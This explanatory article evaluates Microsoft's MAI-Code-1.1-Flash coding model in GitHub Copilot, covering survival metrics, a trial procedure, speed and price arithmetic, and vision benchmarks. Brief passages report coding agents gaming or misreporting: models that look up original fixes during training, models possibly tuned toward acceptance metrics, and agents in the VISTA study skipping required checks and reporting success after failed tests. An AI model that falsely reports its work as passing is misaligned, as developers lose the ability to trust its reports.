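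But ten minutes is a short time, and developers often commit code just to save unfinished work. In the example of the online shop that charged sales tax twice, if the model had deleted the extra call without running the tests, it would have broken the refund page, and the developer might still have kept and committed the change. The code would count as surviving on both measures, and the shop would learn of the mistake when a customer asked for a refund.

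The percentages also treat all code alike. If a model writes 200 lines and the developer corrects one, survival is 99.5%, even if that one line would have deleted the customer database. Developers also remove correct code, for instance when they delete temporary logging or choose a different design.

Return visits are an even weaker measure of correctness. People come back to a model because it is fast, cheap or pleasant to use, or because it failed to fix their bug the first time. The August model is both faster and cheaper than the June model, so a 9% rise in return visits would not be surprising even if its code were no better.

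Xu wrote that "aggregated usage signals from consumer plans" would help improve the model over time. If those signals include survival or acceptance, Microsoft has been training its models toward the measures it uses to judge them. A model can raise its survival rate by writing better code, but also by making smaller changes or writing code that looks familiar.

I therefore read the 4% as mild evidence of better code, though it doesn't measure how often the code is right. It is consistent with the Terminal-Bench result, and I'd be surprised if survival rose when the code had become noticeably worse.

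### What developers have reported

Detailed public accounts of the August model are hard to find, although GitHub opened a community discussion for feedback and Microsoft AI asked users to report problems. There is more about the June model, whose discussion, *MAI-Code-1-Flash is now available for GitHub Copilot*, drew 23 comments and 39 replies. Several commenters asked for additions such as access for company accounts and an offline version. Others had tried the model and complained of mistakes on small tasks and the lack of image input.

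These are anecdotes, and people with a complaint are more likely to post. Microsoft has since added company access, image input and a downloadable version. The complaint about small tasks matters most because Microsoft built the model for them. No published result for the August model shows whether that complaint is justified.

### Running a trial

A team can learn more by testing the model on its own code than from any of these figures, but it has little time left to do so in Copilot. GitHub will remove the August model on December 18, according to both a notice on GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* and KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*.

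Most of the models in the July study have also been removed from Copilot or are due to be. GitHub (2026) scheduled Kimi K2.7 Code for removal on October 2. GPT-5.4 mini was removed on October 19, and GitHub (2026) suggested GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. Haiku 4.5 will be removed on December 14 for everyone except individual subscribers on annual plans, according to Owen's (2026) *What Copilot's December 14 model cutoff means for you*.

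For most teams the sensible candidate is now MAI Code 2 Flash, which GitHub (2026) recommends for targeted edits and routine fixes. Testing the August model still makes sense as a baseline, or for a team that may run the downloadable version. The procedure is the same for any two models:

1. Choose 40 tasks that the team has already finished and that have tests, in roughly the mix of its normal work: bug fixes, refactoring, new tests. Restore the code to its state just before each change and remove the later history. MAI-Thinking-1 looked up original fixes during its training, and other models may do the same.
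2. Give both models every task, with the same request and the same tools, each in a new session. Select the models by name and leave Auto off. Decide by coin toss which goes first.
3. For each attempt, write down the model, whether the tests pass, the number of turns, the AI credits spent and the minutes of human help. Then have a colleague who doesn't know which model wrote the code decide whether to merge it. An attempt succeeds if it passes the tests and the colleague would merge it.
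4. Compare the models on the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. If there are 12 of these, a split of 10 to 2 is fairly convincing, because two equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about 4% of the time. For 9 to 3 the figure is about 15%.
5. Stop after the 40 tasks, even if one model takes an early lead, because leads come and go by chance. The exception is a model that does something dangerous, such as deleting files outside the project.

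A trial of 40 tasks is likely to detect only a large difference between the models. If their results differ on about 30% of tasks, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 25 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 230 tasks. A team that starts on Monday, December 7, has nine working days before the August model leaves Copilot, so it would need to run about nine attempts a day to finish all 80. If the result is inconclusive, the team can reasonably choose based on cost and speed.

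## Estimating how much faster it is

If both of Microsoft's speed claims are right, the August model spends 40% less time writing than the June model. The total time to finish a task falls by less, because the harness still has to run commands and tests. Microsoft has published no timings of whole tasks, but a reasonable guess for ordinary agentic coding is a reduction of 10 to 20%.

### Combining the two claims

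Microsoft AI announced that in Copilot "tokens stream 25% faster" and that the model "uses 25% fewer tokens to complete a task". The first claim is about how quickly text arrives, and the second about how much text the model writes before it finishes. A simple formula combines them:

generation time = tokens written ÷ tokens per second

Suppose the June model writes 10,000 tokens for a task at 100 tokens per second, which takes 100 seconds. The August model would write 7,500 tokens at 125 tokens per second and finish in 60 seconds. The saving is 40% whatever the starting numbers, because 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60. The estimate therefore doesn't require the models' actual tokens-per-second figures, which Microsoft does not give.

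This estimate assumes that "25% faster" means 25% more tokens per second, the usual meaning. If Microsoft meant that each token takes 25% less time, the saving would be 44%. If the model streams faster but writes as much as before, the saving would be 20%.

### Waiting, reading and running tests

Before the first token arrives, the request has to reach the data center and perhaps wait in a queue, and then the model has to process the input. This delay recurs at every step an agent takes. Tools also take time, and a two-minute test suite runs no faster when a different model starts it.

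In the example of the online shop, the agent ran the project's tests twice. Suppose the June model spends 100 seconds writing and each test run takes 50 seconds, for a total of 200 seconds. The August model cuts the writing to 60 seconds but the tests take just as long, so the total falls to 160 seconds, or 20% less. If each test run took 150 seconds, the total would fall from 400 seconds to 360, or 10% less. A developer who asks for an explanation of one function, with no tools involved, would get nearly the full 40% reduction in time.

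VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* includes a sample record of an agent task that lasts about 15 seconds. Two model calls take about 7 seconds in total, a command takes 2 seconds, and reading a file takes 0.05 seconds. The sample doesn't itemize the rest. Even if the model calls consisted entirely of writing, a 40% cut in writing time would save only 2.8 seconds, or 19% of the total. The sample is a manual's illustration and uses an older model, GPT-4o, but it shows that writing can take up less than half of even a short task.

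The formula could also understate the gain. The August model may use fewer tokens because it takes fewer steps, not just because it reasons more briefly at each one. In that case, it also saves the time that the skipped steps would have spent waiting and running tools. Microsoft has not published the number of steps per task.

### The token claim on the benchmarks

The only token counts that Microsoft has published for both models come from the two coding benchmarks. In the August card, Microsoft gave the average number of tokens per completed task. The last column below applies the formula to those counts, assuming that tokens do stream 25% faster:

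| Benchmark | June model | August model | Change in tokens | Change in generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10.8K | 8.6K | −20% | −36% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 14.2K | 17.0K | +20% | −4% |

The counts almost certainly cover only the tokens the model writes, which are the ones the formula uses. Microsoft calls the measure "solution length", and an agent that opens a few source files usually reads far more than 8,600 tokens.

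Neither benchmark shows a 25% cut. On command-line tasks, which Microsoft worked on specifically, the model wrote more than its predecessor. If tools took half the time on those tasks, the overall speed gain would be about 2%.

The increase may have a harmless explanation. The August model solved ten more of the 89 tasks, and those ten were probably hard. If "completed" means solved, they count toward its average but not the June model's. Suppose the August model used an average of 14.2K tokens on 46 tasks, the number the June model solved. The other ten would need to average about 30K to raise the overall average to 17.0K, which is plausible for hard problems. If "completed" instead means finished, right or wrong, then the August model used more tokens per task but also solved more tasks, so tokens per correct solution would be almost the same for both models, at about 27K.

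The June model's token count is also strange. In June, Microsoft reported an average of 21.6K tokens on the previous version of Terminal-Bench. Two months later, the unchanged model averaged 14.2K on the repaired version, 34% fewer, while Haiku 4.5's average barely changed (25K, then 25.5K). The June model's score also fell in the retest, so perhaps it ran with a lower reasoning setting or stopped early on too many tasks. The August model averaged 17.0K, which is 20% more than the June model's retest figure but 21% less than its original one.

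The SWE-Bench Verified figure, by contrast, may overstate the new model's advantage. Haiku's token count on that benchmark fell 23% between June and August, from 27.3K to 20.9K, although Haiku hadn't changed. Microsoft apparently reused the June model's original result, and that model might also have used fewer tokens in a retest. A 23% drop would have brought its count to 8.3K, slightly below the August model's 8.6K.

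The counts for unchanged models differed by 23% and 34% between Microsoft's two rounds of testing, so the benchmarks can neither confirm nor rule out a 25% improvement.

### "25% fewer tokens" and "25% greater token efficiency"

Microsoft AI's announcement describes the improvement as both a 25% gain in efficiency and a 25% cut in tokens, which are different amounts. On SWE-Bench Verified, the August model completes about 25% more tasks with the same number of tokens (10.8 ÷ 8.6 ≈ 1.26), which means it uses about 20% fewer tokens per task. A 25% cut in tokens would be a 33% gain in efficiency.

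Microsoft doesn't state how it reached its figure. It may have correctly described the SWE-Bench result as 25% greater efficiency, then loosely restated that as 25% fewer tokens. If so, the model uses only 20% fewer tokens, and the generation-time saving is 36% rather than 40%, a difference that hardly matters to someone waiting for an answer. Xu was similarly loose in July. Her table shows GPT-5.4 mini using 13% more tokens than the June model, but she writes that the June model uses 13% fewer than GPT-5.4 mini. The correct figure is 11.5% fewer.

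But the sentence claiming fewer tokens begins "In GitHub Copilot", so the figure could come from real use. If so, the benchmark counts are a poor check on it. On SWE-Bench Verified in June, Haiku generated two and a half times as many tokens as the June model, but its total in Xu's A/B test was only 11% higher. GPT-5.4 mini generated 13% fewer tokens than the June model on that benchmark, but its total in the A/B test was 13% higher.

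### Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini

The August model wrote 59% fewer tokens than Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 33% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Compared with GPT-5.4 mini, it wrote 9% and 22% fewer, respectively.

Fewer tokens mean a shorter wait only if the rival doesn't stream much faster, and Microsoft published no speeds for the rivals either. What the counts do give is how much faster each rival would have to stream to finish writing at the same moment as the August model:

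| Rival | SWE-Bench Verified tokens | Speed needed to tie | Terminal-Bench 2.1 tokens | Speed needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.9K | 2.4 times | 25.5K | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.4K | 1.1 times | 21.9K | 1.3 times |

Haiku would need to generate tokens much faster than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to finish as quickly. GPT-5.4 mini would need only a slight advantage on bug fixes, which an ordinary difference between the two companies' servers could easily provide. The comparison is approximate because each company divides text into tokens differently, so 1,000 of Anthropic's tokens may hold more or less code than 1,000 of Microsoft's.

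### What Microsoft has disclosed about serving

Both coding models have about 5 billion active parameters, so each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic. If the new model does stream tokens faster, the likely cause is a change in serving, which is how Microsoft runs the model for customers in its data centers. GitHub credited "model and serving efficiency" for the lower price but gave no speed figure, and Microsoft has not explained what changed.

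An operator can make a model generate text faster in several well-known ways. It can store the parameters with fewer bits (quantization), so that the chip fetches less data for each token. It can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. It can also put fewer customers on each chip, but that raises costs, and Microsoft was cutting its price at the time.

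Microsoft (2026) introduced the Maia 200 in January as a chip for running AI models rather than training them. It can do more than 10 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and more than 5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers. On July 29, two weeks before the August model came out, Suleyman reported "40% better performance per watt" from running Microsoft's own models on the chip.

Performance per watt is the amount of work a chip does for the electricity it uses, so the 40% improvement may not make responses faster. A data center could use all of it to serve more customers on the same power, and each customer would receive text at the same speed as before.

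Microsoft AI had already announced the gain at Build in early June, as a 1.4-fold improvement in performance per watt for its models on the Maia 200 over Nvidia's GB200. The gain could explain a difference between the June and August models only if Microsoft began using the Maia chip for its coding model, or used it more, between the two releases. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which chips serve either model in Copilot. They could be older ones, since Microsoft AI's related Excel model can run on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

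### No independent measurement

No outside tester appears to have published a speed for the August model. A good test would first have to define "faster." Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company times other models every six hours, under load and on several kinds of work, including agentic tasks. Until November 3, the company excluded the wait for the first token when calculating output speed. It now divides the number of tokens by the full length of the request, including that wait.

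The choice of definition affects the size of the speedup. A 500-token answer that starts after two seconds takes seven seconds in all at 100 tokens per second, and six at 125. The streaming is 25% faster, but by the newer definition, which includes the wait, output speed rises by only 17%. Microsoft's use of the word "stream" suggests that it left out the wait. Artificial Analysis excludes the time that tools take, so a developer couldn't use even its figures to work out how long a task will last.

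### How to time it

Developers can no longer check the 25% claim directly in Copilot, because GitHub set September 10 as the June model's removal date (*Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash*, 2026). They can still time the August model against its replacement or another company's model until GitHub removes the August model on December 18.

The easiest way to time a session is in VS Code, where the "..." menu in the Chat view has a Show Agent Debug Logs option. According to VS Code's *Debug chat interactions*, the panel's Summary view shows the session's total duration, token use and tool calls. GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists `/usage` as the command that shows session statistics in the Copilot CLI.

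To find out where the time goes, turn on the setting `github.copilot.chat.otel.enabled`, set the exporter type to `file`, and choose an output file. VS Code then records these measurements, and leaves out prompts and code unless the user asks for them:

| What to measure | Name in the record |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | `copilot_chat.time_to_first_token` |
| Length of each model call | `gen_ai.client.operation.duration` |
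| Tokens written | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| Time spent in each tool | `copilot_chat.tool.call.duration` |
| Length of the whole task | `copilot_chat.agent.invocation.duration` |

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* recommends comparing models by filtering call durations by model name. Streaming speed is the number of tokens written divided by the time between the first token and the end of the call. For example, a call that produces 1,000 tokens in 10 seconds, with the first token arriving after 2 seconds, streams at 125 tokens per second. Tool times are in milliseconds, so they need to be converted before they are added to other times. A scripted test can use the Copilot SDK, which reports tokens and delays for every model call, according to GitHub's *usage and billing*.

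A team that runs the 40-task trial can take its timings from the same attempts. Some precautions help:

- Alternate the models through the day, because servers slow down when they are busy.
- Allow the agent to run commands without asking, in a disposable copy of the project. Otherwise the total may include the minutes a request for permission sat unanswered.
- Compare the median time on tasks that both models solved. A model that gives up after ten seconds will look very fast.

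Whole-task time is the measure to use when choosing a model. If most of that time is spent running tests, a faster test suite will save more time than switching to any other model.

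## Giving the model screenshots and designs

The August model accepts images as well as text, so a developer can attach a screenshot or a design and ask for the code. It did about as well as GPT-5.4 mini in Microsoft's own test of this. It came last of 14 systems at building websites in what appears to be the only outside test that included it. It can probably produce a useful first draft of a single page, but other models are much better at building a whole site from designs.

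### What images add

The June model couldn't take images as input, so a developer whose checkout button was off the edge of the screen had to describe the problem in words. One commenter in GitHub's discussion of the model called it good but, for that reason, "useless" for adjusting pages with Playwright, a tool that lets an agent operate a web browser.

Microsoft AI advertises that the August model understands screenshots, diagrams and designs, but it still outputs only text, including code. For example, a developer could give it a sketch of a database and ask for the commands that create the tables.

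*ScreenCoder* (2025), a paper on turning designs into code, argues that a written description of a page's layout has to be very long and still leaves proportions, spacing and alignment vague. Designers usually start from a sketch or mockup anyway.

### How a language model reads an image

Most such models have a vision encoder, a separate network that cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text tokens, so the model can process image and text together.

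Images take up space in the context. If each image token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, a screenshot of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. A screenshot ten times as tall, such as one of a long page, would need 12,000. Many systems shrink large images first to save tokens, which can make small text unreadable.

Microsoft has not disclosed how the August model divides images, how large they can be or how many tokens they use. GitHub calls the model's vision "native", which usually means that the model processes the image itself instead of relying on another model's description. The August model's extra billion parameters would be about the right size for an image encoder. Interfaze's *Step 3.7 Flash GGUF* describes a somewhat larger model with a 196-billion-parameter language model and a 1.8-billion-parameter encoder.

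In its data summary, Microsoft reported using fewer than 1 million training images, the lowest range on the form. They include interface screenshots, page layouts and general pictures from public datasets and purchased collections. Microsoft used no images from its web crawler and no AI-generated ones, and it removed images from the Copilot user data. It added the training images in post-training, after the model had learned to code from text.

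Training an encoder from scratch typically takes hundreds of millions of images, so Microsoft may have started with one it had already trained. Its documents don't list such an encoder.

### Microsoft's three tests

In the August card, Microsoft reported three tests under the heading of vision. Each cell gives the pass rate and the average number of tokens:

| Model | Text2WebApp | ScreenShot2WebApp | Vision2Web Level 3 |
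|---|---|---|---|
| August model | 74.1%, 17.1K | 42.1%, 10.5K | 11.5%, 15.1K |
| Haiku 4.5 | 11.5%, 60.0K | 10.0%, 33.9K | 13.7%, 36.5K |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.3%, 36.4K | 39.3%, 26.6K | 10.1%, 3.7K |

The August model's best result is its 16-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini on Text2WebApp. As its name indicates, Text2WebApp starts from a written description, so the lead is evidence that the model can build web apps, but not that it can read designs.

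ScreenShot2WebApp does test image input, and the August model leads GPT-5.4 mini on it by 2.8 points. Both tests are internal, and Microsoft hasn't published the number of tasks. Distinguishing a lead that small from chance would take about 2,500 tasks by the usual standard of two standard errors. The August model also used 61% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 mini, which is a much larger difference.

Vision2Web is the only public test of the three, and Haiku leads on it.

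### What Vision2Web asks for

He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, built 193 tasks from real websites, at three levels:

- **Level 1** (100 tasks): reproduce one page from pictures of it on a desktop, a tablet and a phone.
- **Level 2** (66 tasks): build several linked pages from pictures and a short description.
- **Level 3** (27 tasks): build a complete website, with a server and a database, from a requirements document and an average of 8.5 pictures.

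One Level 3 task is a forum for Airbnb hosts, where people log in with a phone number and write, like and reply to posts. An AI agent tests the finished site by following written steps. For example, it fills in a new post's title and topic, leaves the text empty and presses Submit. The site passes this check if it rejects the post and shows an error. The functional score is the share of checks the site passes. For the visual score, another model compares each section of the page with the design and scores it from 0 to 1. Human reviewers agreed with the testing agent on 87% of 250 checks.

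These are the averages of the two scores for four models from 2025, all in the same harness, OpenHands:

| Model | Level 1 (visual only) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 35.2 | 17.2 |

The August model's 11.5 is far below the best of these scores, but the harness affects results here too. GPT-5's Level 3 score, for example, fell to 16.5 in Claude Code. According to the *Vision2Web* website, the maintainers also change the judging models each season, and Microsoft doesn't say which ones it used.

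Microsoft calls its figures pass rates, but they are probably averages like those above, because none of the three matches a whole number of tasks passed out of 27. Three complete successes would be 11.1% and four would be 14.8%. Haiku's 2.2-point lead could come from a single website on which it scored 60 and the August model scored 0.

GPT-5.4 mini probably stopped early on most of the tasks, so its result is a poor measure of its ability. It wrote an average of 3.7K tokens, a few hundred lines of code, for tasks that call for an entire website.

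Level 3 is also the furthest from what most people would ask of a small model. Microsoft published no score for Level 1, which is much closer to "turn this screenshot into a page".

### An outside test

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness, including MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in Copilot. Each had to build ten websites and eight Android apps from written requirements, pictures and layout files exported from the design program Figma. The evaluation software looks for each button, menu and text field in the running app and gives it one score for being in the right place and another for working. It multiplies the two scores, so a perfectly placed button that does nothing gets zero.

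| System | Placement | Behavior | Combined, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (best) | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.586 | 0.517 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.482 | 0.387 |
| August model | 0.409 | 0.418 | 0.293 |

The August model ranked last on websites and second to last on Android apps, where it scored 0.055. It was the only one of the 14 models to score lower on placement than on behavior, which suggests its main weakness is reproducing the layout. It also used more tokens than Luna, with 153,000 per website, not counting cached input, compared with Luna's 84,000.

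Many of the other 13 models are larger and more expensive, and the 13 don't include Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 mini. Those two scored 0.105 and 0.194 on an earlier *VISTA Leaderboard*. Scores there were lower overall (Sonnet 4.6 had 0.248), so the August model's 0.293 doesn't show that it is better than either of them. The four models that appear in both rankings allow a rough comparison. As a share of Sonnet 4.6's score in the same ranking, Haiku scored 42%, the August model 71% and GPT-5.4 mini 78%. The order is the same when any of the other three models is used as the baseline.

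Guo and colleagues also tested the agents without screenshots. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, adding screenshots to the written requirements raised the combined score by only 0.007, plus or minus about 0.1. Screenshots may add little when the written requirements are already detailed, or the agents may have used them poorly.

### Why did Haiku score so low?

Haiku passed only 11.5% of Text2WebApp and 10.0% of ScreenShot2WebApp, although it came close to the August model on SWE-Bench Verified. According to Microsoft's June card, Haiku and the June model scored nearly the same on Artifacts Bench, a test of visual coding, at 36.6 and 36.4.

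Haiku did almost as badly without images, so trouble reading them is an unlikely cause. It may have hit a limit on tokens or time before finishing its apps, since it used 60,000 tokens per task on Text2WebApp, three and a half times as many as the August model. Or the grader may have required every app to start in a particular way, which would fail a working app that started differently. Microsoft trained the August model on synthetic "UI Tasks", and if those follow the same conventions as the test, the model would have learned to follow them.

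Haiku may also be weak at this kind of work. It came last of nine on the earlier VISTA leaderboard, where it ran in Anthropic's own harness. But GPT-5.4 mini scored less than twice as much as Haiku on VISTA and five times as much on Text2WebApp, so weakness alone probably doesn't explain the Text2WebApp result.

Microsoft has not published the tasks, the grading rules, the limits or the records of Haiku's failed attempts, all of which are needed to settle the question. Its notes on method cover only SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Until Microsoft publishes the missing details, the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is more useful.

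### From a screenshot to a working page

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants a page where customers can see their orders. A designer has supplied two pictures of the page, one for desktop and one for phones. The steps below work with any model that accepts images.

Attach both pictures to the message itself, since an agent may never open a picture that sits in a folder. Add a close-up of one order, because small text and icons are the easiest things to misread. Put the real icons in the project under descriptive names, such as `refund-icon.svg`. The words should then supply what the pictures can't:

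> Build the "Your orders" page to match the attached designs, which are 1,440 and 390 pixels wide. The third image is a close-up of one order. Use the components in `src/components` and get the orders from `/api/orders`. The status menu filters the list. "Request refund" opens the existing refund form and appears only on orders delivered in the past 30 days. If there are no orders, show "You haven't ordered anything yet." If loading fails, show an error message and a "Try again" button. Don't change other pages. When you finish, open the page at both widths, compare it with the designs section by section, and list any remaining differences.

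You can check the layout by opening the page at 1,440 and 390 pixels and comparing each version with its design. It helps to work from top to bottom, looking for missing sections first, then checking alignment, wording and color. You should also check 768 pixels, because neither design covers a tablet. If something is wrong, you can send the model a screenshot of the result with a specific correction, such as "The status label belongs to the right of the date, not below it."

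The next step is to test the behavior by clicking every control and logging in as two different customers, one with no orders and one whose order arrived 31 days ago and who shouldn't see the refund button. Blocking the request for orders shows whether the error message appears. The last step is to run the project's tests and check the list of changed files for anything outside the new page.

If the same fault remains after two specific corrections, it makes sense to switch to a stronger model. It will need the original designs, the current code and a list of what is still wrong. For a job with several pages, logins and a database, it makes sense to start with the stronger model. GitHub has a guide to choosing a Copilot model by task. One candidate for the stronger model is MAI Code 2. Microsoft's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* reports that 64% of users preferred MAI Code 2's web interfaces to those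 of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft doesn't say how many people voted or whether the models worked from images.

### Common failures

No developer appears to have published a detailed account of using the August model with images. The two public benchmarks do record how coding agents in general fail at this work:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The agent never opened the design | The right items are there, in a generic arrangement; the session log shows no image |
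| A control isn't connected to anything | A click has no effect |
| The agent chose pictures by file name | A photo or icon is in the wrong place |
| The layout doesn't adapt | The page looks right on a desktop but is misaligned on a phone |
| The site doesn't save its data | A new entry disappears when the page reloads |
| The agent built only the usual case | An empty form goes through without an error |

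Dead controls are the most common of these in VISTA. Guo and colleagues audited 12 systems and found at least one dead control in 90.1% of the websites. In 44.5% of runs the agents never opened the screenshots, and in 73.0% they skipped the page-by-page check that their instructions required. On Vision2Web, He and colleagues found that even the best agents scored 10 to 20% lower on tablet and phone layouts than on desktop ones. Agents also tended to reproduce the home page fairly well but do worse on later pages.

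An agent's own report can't replace these checks. In 8.3% of the VISTA runs, the agent reported success after a check had failed. One agent building a job board wrote a script to test the login and the pages, but the script stopped because a program it needed was missing. The agent still reported in its final message that both worked.

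## Working out what a task costs, and what rivals charge

The August model costs 73% less per token than the June model, so a small agent session that cost about 8 cents in June costs about 2 cents now. The August model launched at the same price as GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI undercut it six weeks later with GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic did the same in October with Claude Haiku 5.5, though only for requests of up to 100,000 tokens.

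### The old and new prices

| Per million tokens | June model | August model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.75 | $0.20 | −73% |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.02 | −73% |
| Output | $4.50 | $1.20 | −73% |

The June model's prices come from a list GitHub published that month, and the August model's prices come from GitHub's list as of November 24. Cached input, which is text the model has already processed in a session and reuses, costs a tenth as much as new input. Output costs six times as much as new input.

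Microsoft AI's "quarter of the price" is a rounded figure. Each new price is 26.7% of the old one, while a true quarter would be $0.1875 for input and $1.125 for output. A team that budgets for a quarter of its old bill will spend about 7% more than planned if its token use stays the same. But if the model also writes 25% fewer tokens per task, as Microsoft AI says, the cost of output per task falls by 80% (0.267 × 0.75 = 0.20).

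These prices apply to Copilot. Microsoft AI also offers the model through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for developers, where customers can pay as they go or reserve capacity. The Foundry listing shows no price per token.

### How Copilot charges for tokens

Copilot moved to metered billing on June 1, according to the coding site vibecodehq. GitHub prices the tokens in each interaction at the model's rates and converts the total into AI credits worth $0.01 each. Every plan includes some credits, and GitHub bills further use at the same per-token rates.

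*Copilot AI Credits*, the Indiana Office of Technology's guide for state agencies, lists a Copilot Business seat at $19 a month with 1,900 credits and an Enterprise seat at $39 with 3,900. The credits from all seats go into a shared pool that resets on the first of the month, and unused credits expire.

Copilot features draw on these credits in different ways. Code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types, are free on all paid plans. For code review, GitHub chooses the model and doesn't disclose which one, so switching to the August model won't make reviews cheaper. GitHub estimates that reviews average $0.25 at the lowest effort level and $10 at the highest. To avoid charges beyond the allowance, an administrator can set a $0 budget and turn on the option that stops usage at the limit.

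Some Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers are still on older annual plans that count requests instead of tokens. For them, GitHub set a multiplier of 0.25, so four requests to the August model use one premium request. A ten-minute agent task uses a quarter of a premium request, the same as a one-line question, so the model is a better deal for long tasks than for short ones.

### The cost of a session

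The Indiana guide uses a session of 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens as its example of agent work. The August model's input price is $0.20 per million tokens, so the session's input costs 1 cent. The output costs 1.2 cents, which brings the total to 2.2 cents, or 2.2 credits.

The second column of this table shows the same session if 40,000 of the input tokens are cached:

| Model | Credits, nothing cached | Credits, 40,000 tokens cached |
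|---|---|---|
| August model | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| June model | 8.25 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.25 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 6.7 |

Haiku's second figure includes Anthropic's fee for storing new text for reuse, which raises the price of that text from $1 to $1.25 per million tokens. OpenAI's newer models have a similar fee, but GitHub lists none for the August model or GPT-5.4 mini.

A session on the August model uses 2.2 credits, so the monthly allowance of one Business seat covers 863 sessions, up from 230 on the June model.

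The price cut saves a company money only if its usage on the June model would exceed its allowance. Suppose 100 developers on Copilot Business each run 20 such sessions a day for 21 working days, with nothing cached. That makes 42,000 sessions. On the June model they would use 346,500 credits, which is 156,500 more than their shared allowance of 190,000, and the company would pay $1,565 extra. On the August model they would use 92,400 credits and pay nothing extra. If they ran only five sessions a day, they would stay within the allowance on either model, so the company would save nothing.

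Caching matters more as a task gets longer, because every step resends the task's whole record. Suppose repairing the shop's sales tax takes ten steps. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 3,000 more, of which the model writes 1,000. The ten requests contain 335,000 input tokens, but only 47,000 are new. Caching reduces the cost of the repair from 7.9 credits to 2.7, made up of 0.9 for new input, 0.6 for cached input and 1.2 for output.

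Caches also expire. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows model prices, quoted OpenAI's promise to keep cached text for at least 30 minutes with GPT-5.6. A developer who returns to a session after a longer break may pay full price for the whole record again, though in this example that would be less than one credit on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

### The cost of a solved task

A cheap session is no bargain if the model fails and the developer has to start over. To include failures, divide the cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed:

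cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ pass rate

On SWE-Bench Verified, the August model averaged 8,600 tokens, which cost 1.03 credits at the output price. It solved 72.6% of the tasks, so each solved task cost 1.03 ÷ 0.726, or 1.4 credits. The same calculation for all four models in Microsoft's August card, at list prices, gives:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
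|---|---|---|
| August model | 1.4 credits | 3.2 credits |
| June model | 6.8 credits | 12.4 credits |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.1 credits | 16.2 credits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 credits | 25.8 credits |

These are partial costs, and they assume that all the tokens Microsoft counted are output. Microsoft doesn't say which tokens it counted. If they are all output, the full cost also includes input, which made up more than half of the cost in the ten-step example. If some are input, the figures in the table are too high. The comparison between the August model, the June model and GPT-5.4 mini is fairly reliable either way, because output costs six times as much as input on all three. The unclear meaning of a "completed" task adds some uncertainty.

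On SWE-Bench Verified, each solved task cost 79% less with the August model than with the June model. On Terminal-Bench, it cost 74% less, almost entirely because of the lower list price, since tokens per correct solution barely changed.

The doubts about Microsoft's accuracy figures don't eliminate the saving either. If the June model's Terminal-Bench score should have been about 60%, its cost per solved task would be 10.7 credits, still more than three times the August model's.

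The developer's time usually costs far more than the tokens. At $60 an hour, five minutes spent discovering that an attempt failed cost $5, as much as 227 of the 2.2-credit sessions. For someone who checks every result by hand, how often a model is right therefore matters much more than whether a session costs one cent or two. Price matters most for high-volume work with little supervision, such as an agent making the same small edit in thousands of files.

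### What rivals charged in August

Microsoft compared the August model with Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which cost roughly four to five times as much per token. Other small models were much closer in price:

| Model | Input | Output | 50,000 in, 10,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| August model | $0.20 | $1.20 | 2.2 credits |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 2.2 credits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | 2.25 credits |
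| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | 2.75 credits |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | 3.25 credits |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | 8.25 credits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 10 credits |

GitHub's June list and the Indiana guide's list from late October give the same prices for GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, so those prices presumably applied in August too. The price of Flash-Lite, a small Google model, comes from a post by Willison, who gave its input price as "$.025". That must be a typo for $0.25, because he was pointing out that Luna had become cheaper than Flash-Lite.

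OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on June 26 at $1 for input and $6 for output. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announces an 80% cut to both prices from July 30, twelve days before Microsoft released MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places the model at roughly the level of the company's earlier "nano" models, the smallest in each family.

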